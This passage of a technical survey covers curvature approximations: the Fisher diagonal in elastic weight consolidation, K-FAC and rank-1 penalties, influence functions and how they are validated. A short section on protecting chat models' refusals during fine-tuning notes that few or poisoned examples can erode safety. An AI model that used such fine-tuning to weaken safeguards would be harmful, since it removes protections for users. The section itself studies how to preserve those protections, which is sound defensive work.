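With the full matrix, training can reach w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, where both losses are zero. The diagonal penalty is (β/2)(w₁² + w₂²), which grows as w₂ moves away from zero, even when the move repairs the old task. Training therefore leaves w₂ at zero and stops at w₁ = 1/(1 + β). With β = 1, each task ends with a loss of 1/8. Increasing β lowers the old task's loss but raises the new task's, and no value of β reaches the solution that the full matrix allows.

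The diagonal approximation can also far underestimate how much the old loss rises. If the old output is the sum of 1,000 weights and the new task raises each of them by 0.01, the output rises by 10 and the old loss by ½ × 10², or 50. The diagonal estimate is ½ × 1,000 × 0.01², or 0.05.

### Five ways to compute the diagonal

Even the diagonal is harder to compute than it looks, and papers that use EWC rarely describe how they did it. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five methods found in public code or papers:

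- The exact method averages over every old image and every possible label, weighting each label by the probability the model gives it.
- A cheaper version does the same for only 500 images.
- The sampled method uses all the images but draws one label for each from the model.
- The empirical method uses the label in the dataset.
- The batched method also uses the dataset's labels, but it combines the gradients of 128 images before squaring them.

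The tests used two standard benchmarks, handwritten digits (Split MNIST) and small photographs (Split CIFAR-10). Each has ten classes, which the network learns two at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. For each method, van de Ven tried a wide range of penalty strengths and reported results for the best one. The table gives the mean final accuracy over 30 random seeds, with standard errors. The last column is the training time each method added to the 627 seconds needed without EWC.

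| Method | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Added time on CIFAR-10 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 345 |
| Exact, 500 images | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 41 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 190 |
| Empirical | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 190 |
| Batched empirical | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 40 |
| No EWC | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 0 |

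EWC itself clearly helps. On CIFAR-10, every version beats ordinary training by at least about 14 points, roughly nine times the standard error of the difference.

The ranking among the five is much less certain. Van de Ven describes exact computation as substantially better on CIFAR-10, but its lead over the empirical Fisher is 1.63 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the runs are independent. A gap of 1.6 standard errors is suggestive at best. Exact computation leads sampled labels by only 1.2 standard errors, and the empirical and batched methods are indistinguishable. Comparing the methods seed by seed might be more precise, but that can't be done from the published averages.

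It still makes practical sense to prefer the exact method on 500 images, because it takes the same time as the batched shortcut and probably does no worse.

### The batching shortcut

The batched method probably exists because PyTorch, the most popular library for training networks, processes many examples at once and returns only their combined gradient. Computing the Fisher diagonal requires squaring each example's gradient separately. Running one example at a time gives the separate gradients but is slow. Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular libraries for continual learning, square the combined gradient instead, and van de Ven thinks this has probably made the batched method the most common in the field.

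Squaring and averaging do not commute. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, the average of the squares is 1 but the square of the average is 0. More generally, let a weight's gradient have mean m and variance s² across examples. For a batch of b independent examples,

average of squares = m² + s², expected square of the average = m² + s²/b

At the end of training, m is close to zero, so the shortcut shrinks the estimate by a factor of about b, or 128 in these experiments. Every weight's estimate shrinks by roughly the same factor, so the relative strengths of the penalties on different weights stay about the same, and a larger β can compensate. This fits both of van de Ven's findings. The batched method matched the empirical Fisher's best accuracy, but on Split MNIST it needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact method did.

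A researcher who tunes β will therefore never notice the problem, but one who copies β from another paper may get a penalty a hundred times too weak.

Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for every weight. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) used this average in place of the Fisher diagonal, which avoids computing the diagonal separately. On Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes each, EWC reached 75.96% accuracy with the diagonal computed in the usual way and 75.30% with the rescaled substitute. Without rescaling, and with the original penalty strength, accuracy fell to 61.53%.

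The right factor is not obvious in advance. Their theory points to the batch size, but in EWC they got the best results by multiplying by the number of examples in the original Fisher estimate. They say they have no formal justification for this.

### Whether the empirical Fisher is good enough

Four of the five methods directly estimate either the true Fisher or the empirical Fisher, and the choice between those two has caused the most argument. Kunstner and colleagues object to the empirical Fisher mainly because of its effect in optimisation, where an algorithm divides the gradient by the curvature. With one weight and one example whose gradient is g, the empirical Fisher is g², so the step is g/g² = 1/g. As the gradient shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 near the minimum, the step grows from 10 to 100. In one of their regression tests, on house prices, steps computed with the empirical Fisher pointed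 almost opposite to those computed with the true Fisher.

EWC avoids this failure because it never divides by the matrix, but it can still protect the wrong weights. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the dataset's label a probability p. Each example's contribution to the diagonal is the squared slope of the classifier's score, multiplied by p(1 − p) for the true Fisher or (1 − p)² for the empirical one. The two factors are equal when p is 0.5. When p is 0.99, the true Fisher's factor is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher's is 0.0001. When the model is wrong and p is 0.1, they are 0.09 and 0.81. As with squared error, the examples that the old model got wrong dominate the empirical Fisher, so EWC oddly gives the most protection to the model's behaviour on those examples.

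Chaudhry and colleagues recommended the empirical Fisher for EWC on the usual grounds that it approximates the true Fisher when the model fits the data well. In the example, this works if the labels are noisy and the model is well calibrated. Among inputs where the model gives one label a probability of 0.9, the other label is then correct a tenth of the time, so the empirical factors average 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, the same as the true factor. But if the model is 99% confident and always right, the true factor is 99 times the empirical one.

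The same arithmetic suggests why sampling labels might do worse than the exact method, even when the exact method uses far fewer images. At p = 0.99, a sampled label contributes 0.0001 in 99 draws out of 100 and 0.98 in the other. If p were 0.99 for every image, about 100 of the 10,000 images in each CIFAR-10 task would supply nearly the whole estimate. The exact method avoids this noise because it counts both labels for every image.

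Li and colleagues responded to the case against the empirical Fisher by testing their substitute in six settings, including pruning, merging models and choosing which weights to fine-tune. In each, it performed about as well as the usual Fisher diagonal and better than a baseline that used no Fisher information. EWC was the only setting where the overall scale of the estimate mattered, as the others needed only the relative importance of weights. This supports the view that ranking weights requires a less accurate curvature estimate than optimisation does. But the "Fisher" in their comparison was the empirical diagonal, so the results show only that one average of squared gradients can replace another. They did not measure how much worse either performs than the true Fisher or a matrix with off-diagonal entries.

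### Penalties that keep interactions between weights

In 2018, Ritter, Botev and Barber replaced EWC's diagonal Fisher with a Kronecker-factored matrix. Few others adopted this at the time, and the diagonal remained standard, but recent work has returned to Kronecker factoring.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They found that at most noise levels the gradients for different images point in nearly the same direction. The empirical Fisher is then close to a single outer product, cμμᵀ, where μ is the average gradient, and the penalty becomes

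(β/2) c (μᵀ(θ − θ_old))²

This takes no more storage than a diagonal. In a model small enough to compute the full matrix, the diagonal's relative error was close to 1.0 at every noise level, the same error as replacing the whole matrix with zeros. When a matrix of this form is spread over many weights, almost all its size is off the diagonal, as in the example with 1,000 weights.

In the main experiments, a model learned new classes of images in stages. Training combined each penalty with replay, in which the new model also learns to imitate the old one on images the old one generated. The table gives the average Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones. The number in brackets is the average rise in this distance since each task was learned. Lower is better for both.

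| Dataset | Replay only | Replay and diagonal | Replay and rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.1 (2.3) | 14.3 (5.2) | 7.6 (0.6) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19.1 (3.9) | 27.7 (9.1) | 15.4 (0.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.2 (16.6) | 72.6 (17.9) | 50.5 (7.4) |
| ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 69.0 (46.2) | 73.8 (25.8) | 48.5 (15.2) |

The rank-1 penalty performs best in every comparison, but the comparison is unfair to the diagonal because Wang and colleagues used a penalty strength β of 15,000 throughout. The best β varies so much between versions of the diagonal that it probably also differs between a diagonal and a rank-1 matrix. A tuned diagonal penalty could not have done noticeably worse than replay alone, since setting β to zero would have given the replay-only result.

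Without replay, the rank-1 penalty had no consistent advantage over the diagonal one, and on CIFAR-10 both penalties gave worse images than plain fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to tasks whose good solutions lie far apart in weight space. No curvature matrix can help if no weights near the old ones work for both tasks.

Matrices of rank two to five all scored worse than the rank-1 version on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, even though they can in principle capture more of the curvature. This is probably because the iterative method used to estimate them had not converged.

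Task arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison. It combines skills by fine-tuning separate copies of a model and adding up their weight changes. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) penalised each copy for weight changes that would alter the model's outputs on the other tasks. They replaced the network with its linear approximation, so the penalty with the full matrix is exactly quadratic and the only error comes from approximating that matrix. The table shows average accuracy on eight image-recognition tasks after adding the weight changes without tuning their scale. In the last column, the penalty used the other tasks' actual data.

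| Model, smallest first | No penalty | Diagonal | K-FAC | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 76.7% | 80.1% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.2% | 82.9% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 88.0% | 87.9% | 91.6% | 90.9% |

K-FAC gains between four and six points over the diagonal and matches the penalty that uses real data, so the information K-FAC discards hardly matters here. On the largest model, the diagonal doesn't help. K-FAC requires only modest extra computation. Porrello and colleagues estimated the matrices for all eight tasks in four minutes, using 128 images per task. On six language tasks, K-FAC did less well, reaching 78.7% compared with 81.3% for the penalty that uses real data, and they suggest that text may need an even better approximation.

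The penalty is less reliable when the network is not linearised, as in most fine-tuning. When only the attention layers of the smallest model were trained, without linearisation, K-FAC raised accuracy from 22.5% to 60.3% when the scale was not tuned, and from 78.2% to 83.1% when it was.

### What curvature at the old weights leaves out

Like Optimal Brain Damage, EWC assumes that training has converged and ignores any remaining slope in the old loss. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) measured how much of the damage to an old task came from slope and how much from curvature. In a convolutional network that forgot slowly, the slope accounted for 57% of the damage, which even a penalty built on the exact Hessian would have missed. The slope also predicted forgetting better than curvature did (0.43 against 0.17).

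Curvature can also change during training. The same work tested a one-step probe that multiplies the old task's Hessian by the new task's first gradient, to estimate how far new training will move the weights along the old task's sharp directions. When the convolutional network forgot quickly, 77% of the damage came from curvature. The measured curvature term predicted forgetting well (0.73), but the probe barely predicted it (0.19). One possible explanation is that the Hessian changed quickly along the training path. EWC is vulnerable to the same problem, because it measures curvature once and keeps using that measurement however far the weights move. The probe worked well when pretrained features were held fixed (0.79 and 0.75), so the failure depends on the setting.

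*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that when a model trains on a narrow task under fixed conditions, its progress on the task and its loss of general ability follow a shared curve, and that many methods for stabilising training mainly slow the movement along it. The diagonal penalty in the two-weight example does the same. Its solutions, w₁ = 1/(1 + β) with w₂ = 0, all lie on the path that ordinary training takes from the old weights, so stopping early would work just as well. Using the full matrix gives a solution off that path.

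### Protecting safety behaviour during fine-tuning

A chat model's refusals are old behaviour in the same sense, and fine-tuning easily damages them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that as few as ten examples can compromise safety and that even harmless datasets weaken it. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have the original safety data, so a penalty like EWC is attractive.

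*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety training as the old task and adapts EWC to preserve it while a language model learns from harmless or poisoned data. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses Fisher information to guide fine-tuning away from the weights that matter most for behaviour such as refusals. *Act on What You See* (2026) instead protects an earlier skill during safety training. A robot first learns to move politely among people, and a diagonal penalty then preserves that skill while the robot learns to slow down or stop before collisions.

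It remains unclear whether a diagonal Fisher is enough to protect refusals. The comparisons with K-FAC and rank-1 penalties described above used image models and short language tasks, and none measured refusals.

A diagonal Fisher may not be enough to protect refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses a Fisher matrix computed block by block to analyse how fine-tuning damages them. In that analysis, the damage depends on how sharp the leading directions are and how far fine-tuning moves the weights along them. Those directions are usually combinations of weights, which a diagonal matrix cannot represent.

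The estimate in that work is also an empirical Fisher, computed on harmful prompts with refusals as the labels. By the arithmetic in the two-class example, a refusal that the model already gives with 99% probability would add about a hundredth as much to this estimate as to the true Fisher. An EWC penalty built the same way would depend mostly on the prompts where the model was least likely to refuse, and its strength would need retuning for each model.

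## The dispute over whether influence functions are fragile

Influence functions have failed to predict what happens after retraining a network without one example. Most of the evidence since then suggests that the causes were the assumptions behind the formula and the retraining tests researchers used to check it. A poor curvature estimate was an obvious possible cause because influence functions, unlike EWC, multiply by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which magnifies errors in flat directions.

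### Deriving the formula

An example is either in the training set or not, but the derivation needs something that varies smoothly. It therefore lowers the example's weight gradually. Let L(θ) be the average loss over N training examples and L(z, θ) the loss on example z. The new objective is

Q(θ, ε) = L(θ) − εL(z, θ)

This is the original loss when ε = 0, and setting ε = 1/N removes example z from it. Let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise Q for a given ε.

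The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the gradient is zero. As ε grows the minimum moves, and the gradient of Q stays zero along its path:

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε gives

(H − ε∇²L(z)) · dθ/dε − ∇L(z) = 0

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket vanishes, which leaves H · dθ/dε = ∇L(z). Solving for dθ/dε requires an invertible Hessian. If the loss is perfectly flat in some direction, the equation has either no solution or infinitely many. Otherwise

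dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z)

This is the exact rate at which the minimum starts to move. The last step assumes that the change is small enough to follow a straight line all the way to ε = 1/N:

θ(1/N) ≈ θ(0) + (1/N)H⁻¹∇L(z)

Multiplying the shift by the gradient of some output m gives the influence on that output.

A model with one weight shows the error from the last step alone. The weight θ is fitted to ten numbers that average 5, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)², so training ends at θ = 5. One of the numbers is 14, and removing it moves the average to 4, a shift of −1. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula divides this gradient by the Hessian and by the ten numbers, so it predicts a shift of −0.9.

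*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) also assumed a strictly convex loss, which has only one minimum. Neural networks violate that assumption, but *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strict local minimum is enough. The formula then predicts how that minimum moves, but not which minimum a new training run would find.

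### The early solvers

Koh and Liang used two iterative solvers to bring influence functions from statistics to modern machine learning. Both solvers use a matrix-vector product that takes about as long to compute for each example as a gradient.

Conjugate gradient computes H⁻¹v by finding the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. An exact answer takes as many steps as there are weights, and each step goes through the whole training set, so in practice people stop early.

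LiSSA avoids this by using a series:

H⁻¹v = v + (I − H)v + (I − H)²v + …

At each step, the method replaces H with the Hessian of one randomly drawn example, and it averages several repeats to reduce the noise. Scaling the loss so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1 makes the series converge, but it converges slowly in flat directions, so stopping early acts like extra damping. The first ten terms add up to 6.5 instead of 10 for an eigenvalue of 0.1, and to just under 10 instead of 1,000 for an eigenvalue of 0.001.

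Either solver has to compute H⁻¹∇m only once for each output of interest. The influence of each training example is then a dot product with that vector.

On a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that influence function predictions for the 500 most influential examples closely matched the results of actual retraining. The LiSSA approximation was also accurate, with ten repeats of 5,000 steps. They also reported a match for a convolutional network, but it had only 2,600 weights.

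### The finding that opened the dispute

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) asked in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* which other networks influence functions would work for. They removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the trained weights, and compared the actual change in loss on a test example with the predicted change.

The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and needed damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. In one deep network, stronger weight decay raised the correlation from 0.47 to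 0.72.

The table gives rank correlations for larger networks, listed roughly from shallow to deep. Each correlation covers the 40 training images with the most influence on one test image, which has either the highest loss or a median loss.

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Digits, highest loss, no weight decay | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss | Photographs, highest loss, no weight decay |
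|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With 40 images, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true value is zero, so many of the gaps between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance. The overall decline from the small CNN to ResNet-50 is much clearer. Weight decay does not reliably help, since three of the five networks trained on photographs scored higher without it.

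The accuracy of the estimates also depended on the choice of training examples. For the small CNN, the estimates were poor for examples of low influence, even with weight decay. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. But when Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more epochs without removing any data, the loss on one of those test images fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

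### The case against the validation procedure

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found that weight decay still helped, but that depth and width had no statistically significant effect. They suggested that the earlier trend with depth and width came from too few runs.

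However, their replication was an easier test, because they computed influence for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, fitting an ordinary classifier's last layer is a convex problem like logistic regression, so extra depth was less likely to make the influence estimates worse. On digits and photographs, where they repeated each experiment ten times, the correlation again fell sharply as the networks grew.

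Epifano and colleagues also objected to the use of rank correlation and to the retraining. Two networks both scored a rank correlation of about 0.85, although in one of them the predicted changes were far from the true ones. This is a fair criticism, but it shows that rank correlation can make influence functions look more accurate than they are, which doesn't help explain low scores. The objection to retraining is more relevant. When training resumed, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on digits. The jump suggested that the network had left its original minimum, and the influence formula only describes how that minimum moves. They acknowledge that they could not tell exactly where or why the procedure fails.

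### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random weights and continuing from the trained ones. A network has many minima, and the two runs can end in different ones.
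- The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to every eigenvalue is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖² to the objective, which holds the weights near their trained values θ_s.
- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped before it reached a minimum. Any further training then also finishes the interrupted run.
- Linearisation error comes from following a straight line to ε = 1/N.
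- Solver error comes from the approximate inversion by LiSSA or conjugate gradient.

The ten-number example shows how non-convergence can mislead. Suppose training stopped at θ = 3. Continuing without the number 14 takes θ to 4, so removing a large number seems to have raised θ. But continuing with all ten numbers would have taken θ to 5, so the removal actually lowered it by 1. The influence formula, applied at θ = 3, predicts a shift of −1.1, which has the right sign and nearly the right size.

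Bae and colleagues tested several models, removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each. They measured every gap between two networks as the average distance between their outputs on the training data.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
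| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Linearisation and solver error are tiny except in the transformer, where they make up about 5% of the total. These distances do not show how much each gap changes a ranking of examples, because a shift common to every removal would leave the ranking unchanged.

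### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues argue that warm start, proximity and non-convergence are not errors at all, because influence functions estimate something other than the result of retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the weights that minimise

average of D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ_s, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on training input xᵢ, and D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far that output has moved from the trained model's output. For squared error, D is half the squared change. The objective pushes the trained model to do worse on example z while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its weights. At ε = 0, the trained weights are the exact minimum, even if training stopped early.

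In the ten-number example with θ = 3 and no damping, the PBRF moves the weight by −1.22, compared with the formula's −1.1.

Across five networks trained on digits, the rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12. The estimates' correlation with the results of continued training ranged from −0.51 to 0.58. Their correlation with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) was 0.52 on LeNet and between 0.76 and 0.99 on the other four networks.

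This agreement is partly built in. At the trained weights, the curvature of the PBRF objective is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix plus damping, so the usual influence formula is the linear approximation to the PBRF. A high correlation between the two shows that the solver works and that the linear approximation is adequate, but not that the PBRF is worth knowing.

Two other experiments provide some independent support. In the first, Bae and colleagues continued training with and without a given example and compared the difference in results with the influence estimates. Across four datasets, this gave rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.75, up from between −0.14 and 0.57. In the second, they gave random labels to 10% of a set of digits and ranked each example by its influence on its own loss. When they used the PBRF, the top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled digits,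 and influence functions did similarly well.

The PBRF has since become a standard justification for the damped Gauss-Newton formula. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it.

### Noise in the retraining test

Retraining would have another problem even if influence functions did estimate its result. Two runs on identical data give different models, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes the model much less than changing the random seed does.

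Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". They measured this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, using unrolled differentiation, which traces an example's effect through every step of training. Its predictions had a near-zero correlation with the results from single retrained models. The correlation approached 0.9 as they increased the number of seeds they averaged over into the hundreds.

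That experiment did not test influence functions directly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence formula, apart from movement along perfectly flat directions. In a separate test on the concrete data, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Influence functions would therefore probably also do well when checked against averaged retraining, at least for a small, well-trained network.

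Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for how much noise lowers a correlation. Let ν be the variance between seeds divided by the variance of the true effects. If a method's correlation with the true effects is ρ, then averaging R retrained models for each removal gives a measured correlation of

ρ / √(1 + ν/R)

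Even with random halves of the training data removed, which should produce a strong signal, ν was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on 50,000 photographs. For this classifier, a perfect method would score only 0.48 against single runs and 0.77 against averages of five runs. Noise mattered much less for two language models, where ν was 0.19 and 0.39.

The ratio is far worse for single examples. If the effects of examples simply add up, removing a random half of 50,000 images produces about 12,500 times as much variance as removing one random image. ν would then be about 43,000, and a perfect method would score 0.005 against single runs. Reaching 0.9 would take about 180,000 runs per image. Testing only the most influential examples reduces the problem, as does using the same seeds with and without the example. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that pairs runs in this way on a small language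 model with 1,024 training sequences, and testing 50 removals still took 2,550 training runs.

### How much of the failure comes from the curvature

Inaccurate inversion of the curvature matrix explains little of the failure in these experiments. On Iris, Basu and colleagues found that LiSSA was only marginally worse than the exact inverse, though the difference grew with depth. The fall from 0.97 to 0.508 occurred with the exact Hessian. Random seeds cannot explain that fall either, because training resumed from the networks' trained weights and used the whole dataset at every step. It more likely occurred because the singular Hessian violated the derivation's assumptions. Without weight decay, the predicted weight changes were also much further from the real ones.

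Replacing the Gauss-Newton matrix with the full Hessian did not help. When Bae and colleagues tried this on four datasets, the rank correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.24 to 0.32, compared with 0.00 to 0.12 for the Gauss-Newton matrix. With only 20 removals per dataset, none of these values is clearly different from zero.

Damping, a choice about how to invert the matrix, is the exception. It produced the entire proximity gap, which was almost 50 times the solver error in the autoencoder. This gap still matters to someone who wants to know the effect of removing data, even if it is treated as part of a different question.

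These experiments show that influence functions can disagree with retraining even when the curvature is nearly exact, so a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining is not evidence of a bad curvature approximation. None of them tested a diagonal or K-FAC matrix, so they do not show that approximations that take less compute are safe to use.

### Predicting the effect of removing data

No method can reliably predict how a single example in a large dataset will affect the outcome of one new training run, because the random seed usually matters more than the example. Predicting the average over many runs is more realistic, but the average can miss some effects. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

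Removing groups of examples gives a stronger signal, and retraining without a few groups checks the scores directly. Vary and colleagues show that two seeds per group can be enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. But the small-change assumption holds less well for large groups. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more data. In a preliminary test by Basu and colleagues, group estimates for a ResNet-18 trained on digits had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.21 with retraining results.

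Influence scores are easier to justify for choosing which examples to inspect than for predicting the effect of deleting them. In the mislabelled-digit experiment, a person could check each label directly, so the ranking was useful even without an accurate forecast of retraining. Someone who plans to delete data because of its predicted effect on the model has to retrain to check the prediction.

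## Which approximation step does the damage

Retraining a model on random halves of its data changes it enough to show which curvature approximations best predict the change. In small networks, better approximations generally make better predictions. But the step that distorts the curvature matrix most often isn't the one that harms predictions most, so matrix error alone is a poor guide for choosing an approximation.

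### The linear datamodeling score

The usual measure of these predictions is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced. To compute it for one test example, researchers draw M random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and retrain the model on each. They average each subset's result over several random seeds, because single runs are noisy. They then predict each result by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, usually averaged over many test examples. If there are no ties, the correlation for one test example is

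LDS = 1 − 6Σd²/(M(M² − 1))

where d is the difference between a subset's predicted rank and its actual rank.

Suppose a training set has four examples with influence scores A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 and D = −3, where a positive score means that training on the example raises the output.

| Subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual average output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
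| A, C | 5 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| B, C | 3 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 |
| A, D | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Doubling every score would leave the LDS unchanged, so a curvature matrix that is wrong only in its overall scale gets the same LDS as a correct one. Subset size also seems to matter little. When *TRAK* compared subsets containing 50% and 75% of an image dataset, test images with a high LDS at one size tended to have a high LDS at the other.

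*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS tests only sums of individual scores, which can miss joint effects. If two training images are duplicates, removing either one may change nothing while removing both changes a lot, and no pair of individual scores can express that.

### Splitting the error into steps

Hong and colleagues used the LDS to compare the approximations one step at a time. Their dataset had 1,797 images of handwritten digits, 1,617 for training. The networks had one to eight layers of 16 to 128 units, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. All used the tanh activation, which is smooth, so the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton discards could be non-zero within layers as well as between them.

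For each setting, Hong and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each, about 5,000 in all. Averaging over 50 networks removes much of the noise from random seeds, although they note that some uncertainty remained for deep networks and those trained briefly.

With the cut-off of 10⁻⁴ described earlier and no damping, they measured the error of an approximate matrix Ĥ as the average over training gradients v of

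‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖²

A perfect inverse would give 0, and replacing the inverse with zeros would give 1. Even the exact Hessian has some error whenever part of a gradient lies along a direction that the cut-off drops.

The matrices ranked in almost the same order on both measures. The Hessian was best, with the Gauss-Newton matrix close behind in most settings, followed by block-diagonal Gauss-Newton, EK-FAC and K-FAC. These results are better evidence for the full Hessian than the earlier tests by Bae and colleagues, which removed only 20 examples per dataset and found no clear benefit.

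The next table splits the total change from the Hessian to K-FAC into its four steps. The first number in each cell is the step's share of the rise in matrix error, and the second is its share of the fall in LDS, both in per cent. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Network and training | Hessian to Gauss-Newton | Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
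|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers of 16 units, 10 epochs | 3.5 / 71.6 | 6.7 / 13.1 | 29.6 / −2.3 | 60.2 / 17.6 |
| 8 layers of 16 units, 100 epochs | 2.6 / 19.4 | 12.6 / 26.3 | 26.8 / 30.4 | 58.1 / 24.0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units, 1,000 epochs | 0.0 / 5.2 | 8.3 / 47.0 | 50.7 / 8.7 | 41.0 / 39.2 |
| 4 layers of 16 units, 100 epochs | 0.2 / 39.7 | 9.2 / 25.0 | 38.6 / 11.7 | 52.0 / 23.6 |
| 1 layer of 16 units, 100 epochs | 0.1 / 11.7 | 6.6 / 8.8 | 28.5 / 33.8 | 64.8 / 45.6 |
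| 1 layer of 32 units, 100 epochs | 1.3 / 11.8 | 19.9 / 47.3 | 9.1 / 10.0 | 69.7 / 30.9 |
| 1 layer of 64 units, 100 epochs | 3.8 / 18.6 | 21.6 / 25.4 | 39.2 / 20.8 | 35.4 / 35.2 |
| 1 layer of 128 units, 100 epochs | 9.2 / 14.5 | 19.9 / 42.8 | 26.2 / 10.5 | 44.8 / 32.2 |

Across training lengths, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounts for 41% to 60% of the matrix error, but most of the lost LDS comes from other steps. At 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix causes 3.5% of the error and 72% of the lost LDS. At 1,000 epochs, dropping the links between layers causes 8% of the error and 47% of the lost LDS. The −2.3 in the first row means EK-FAC scored slightly better than the more accurate block-diagonal matrix.

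The paper's text describes the 72% as a drop of 71.6 percentage points, but the LDS figures in every row add up to 100, so they are shares of the total loss, and a large share can be a small drop. Hong and colleagues found that the matrices' scores moved closer together as training went on, so the 47% at 1,000 epochs is a share of a smaller loss than the 72% at 10 epochs.

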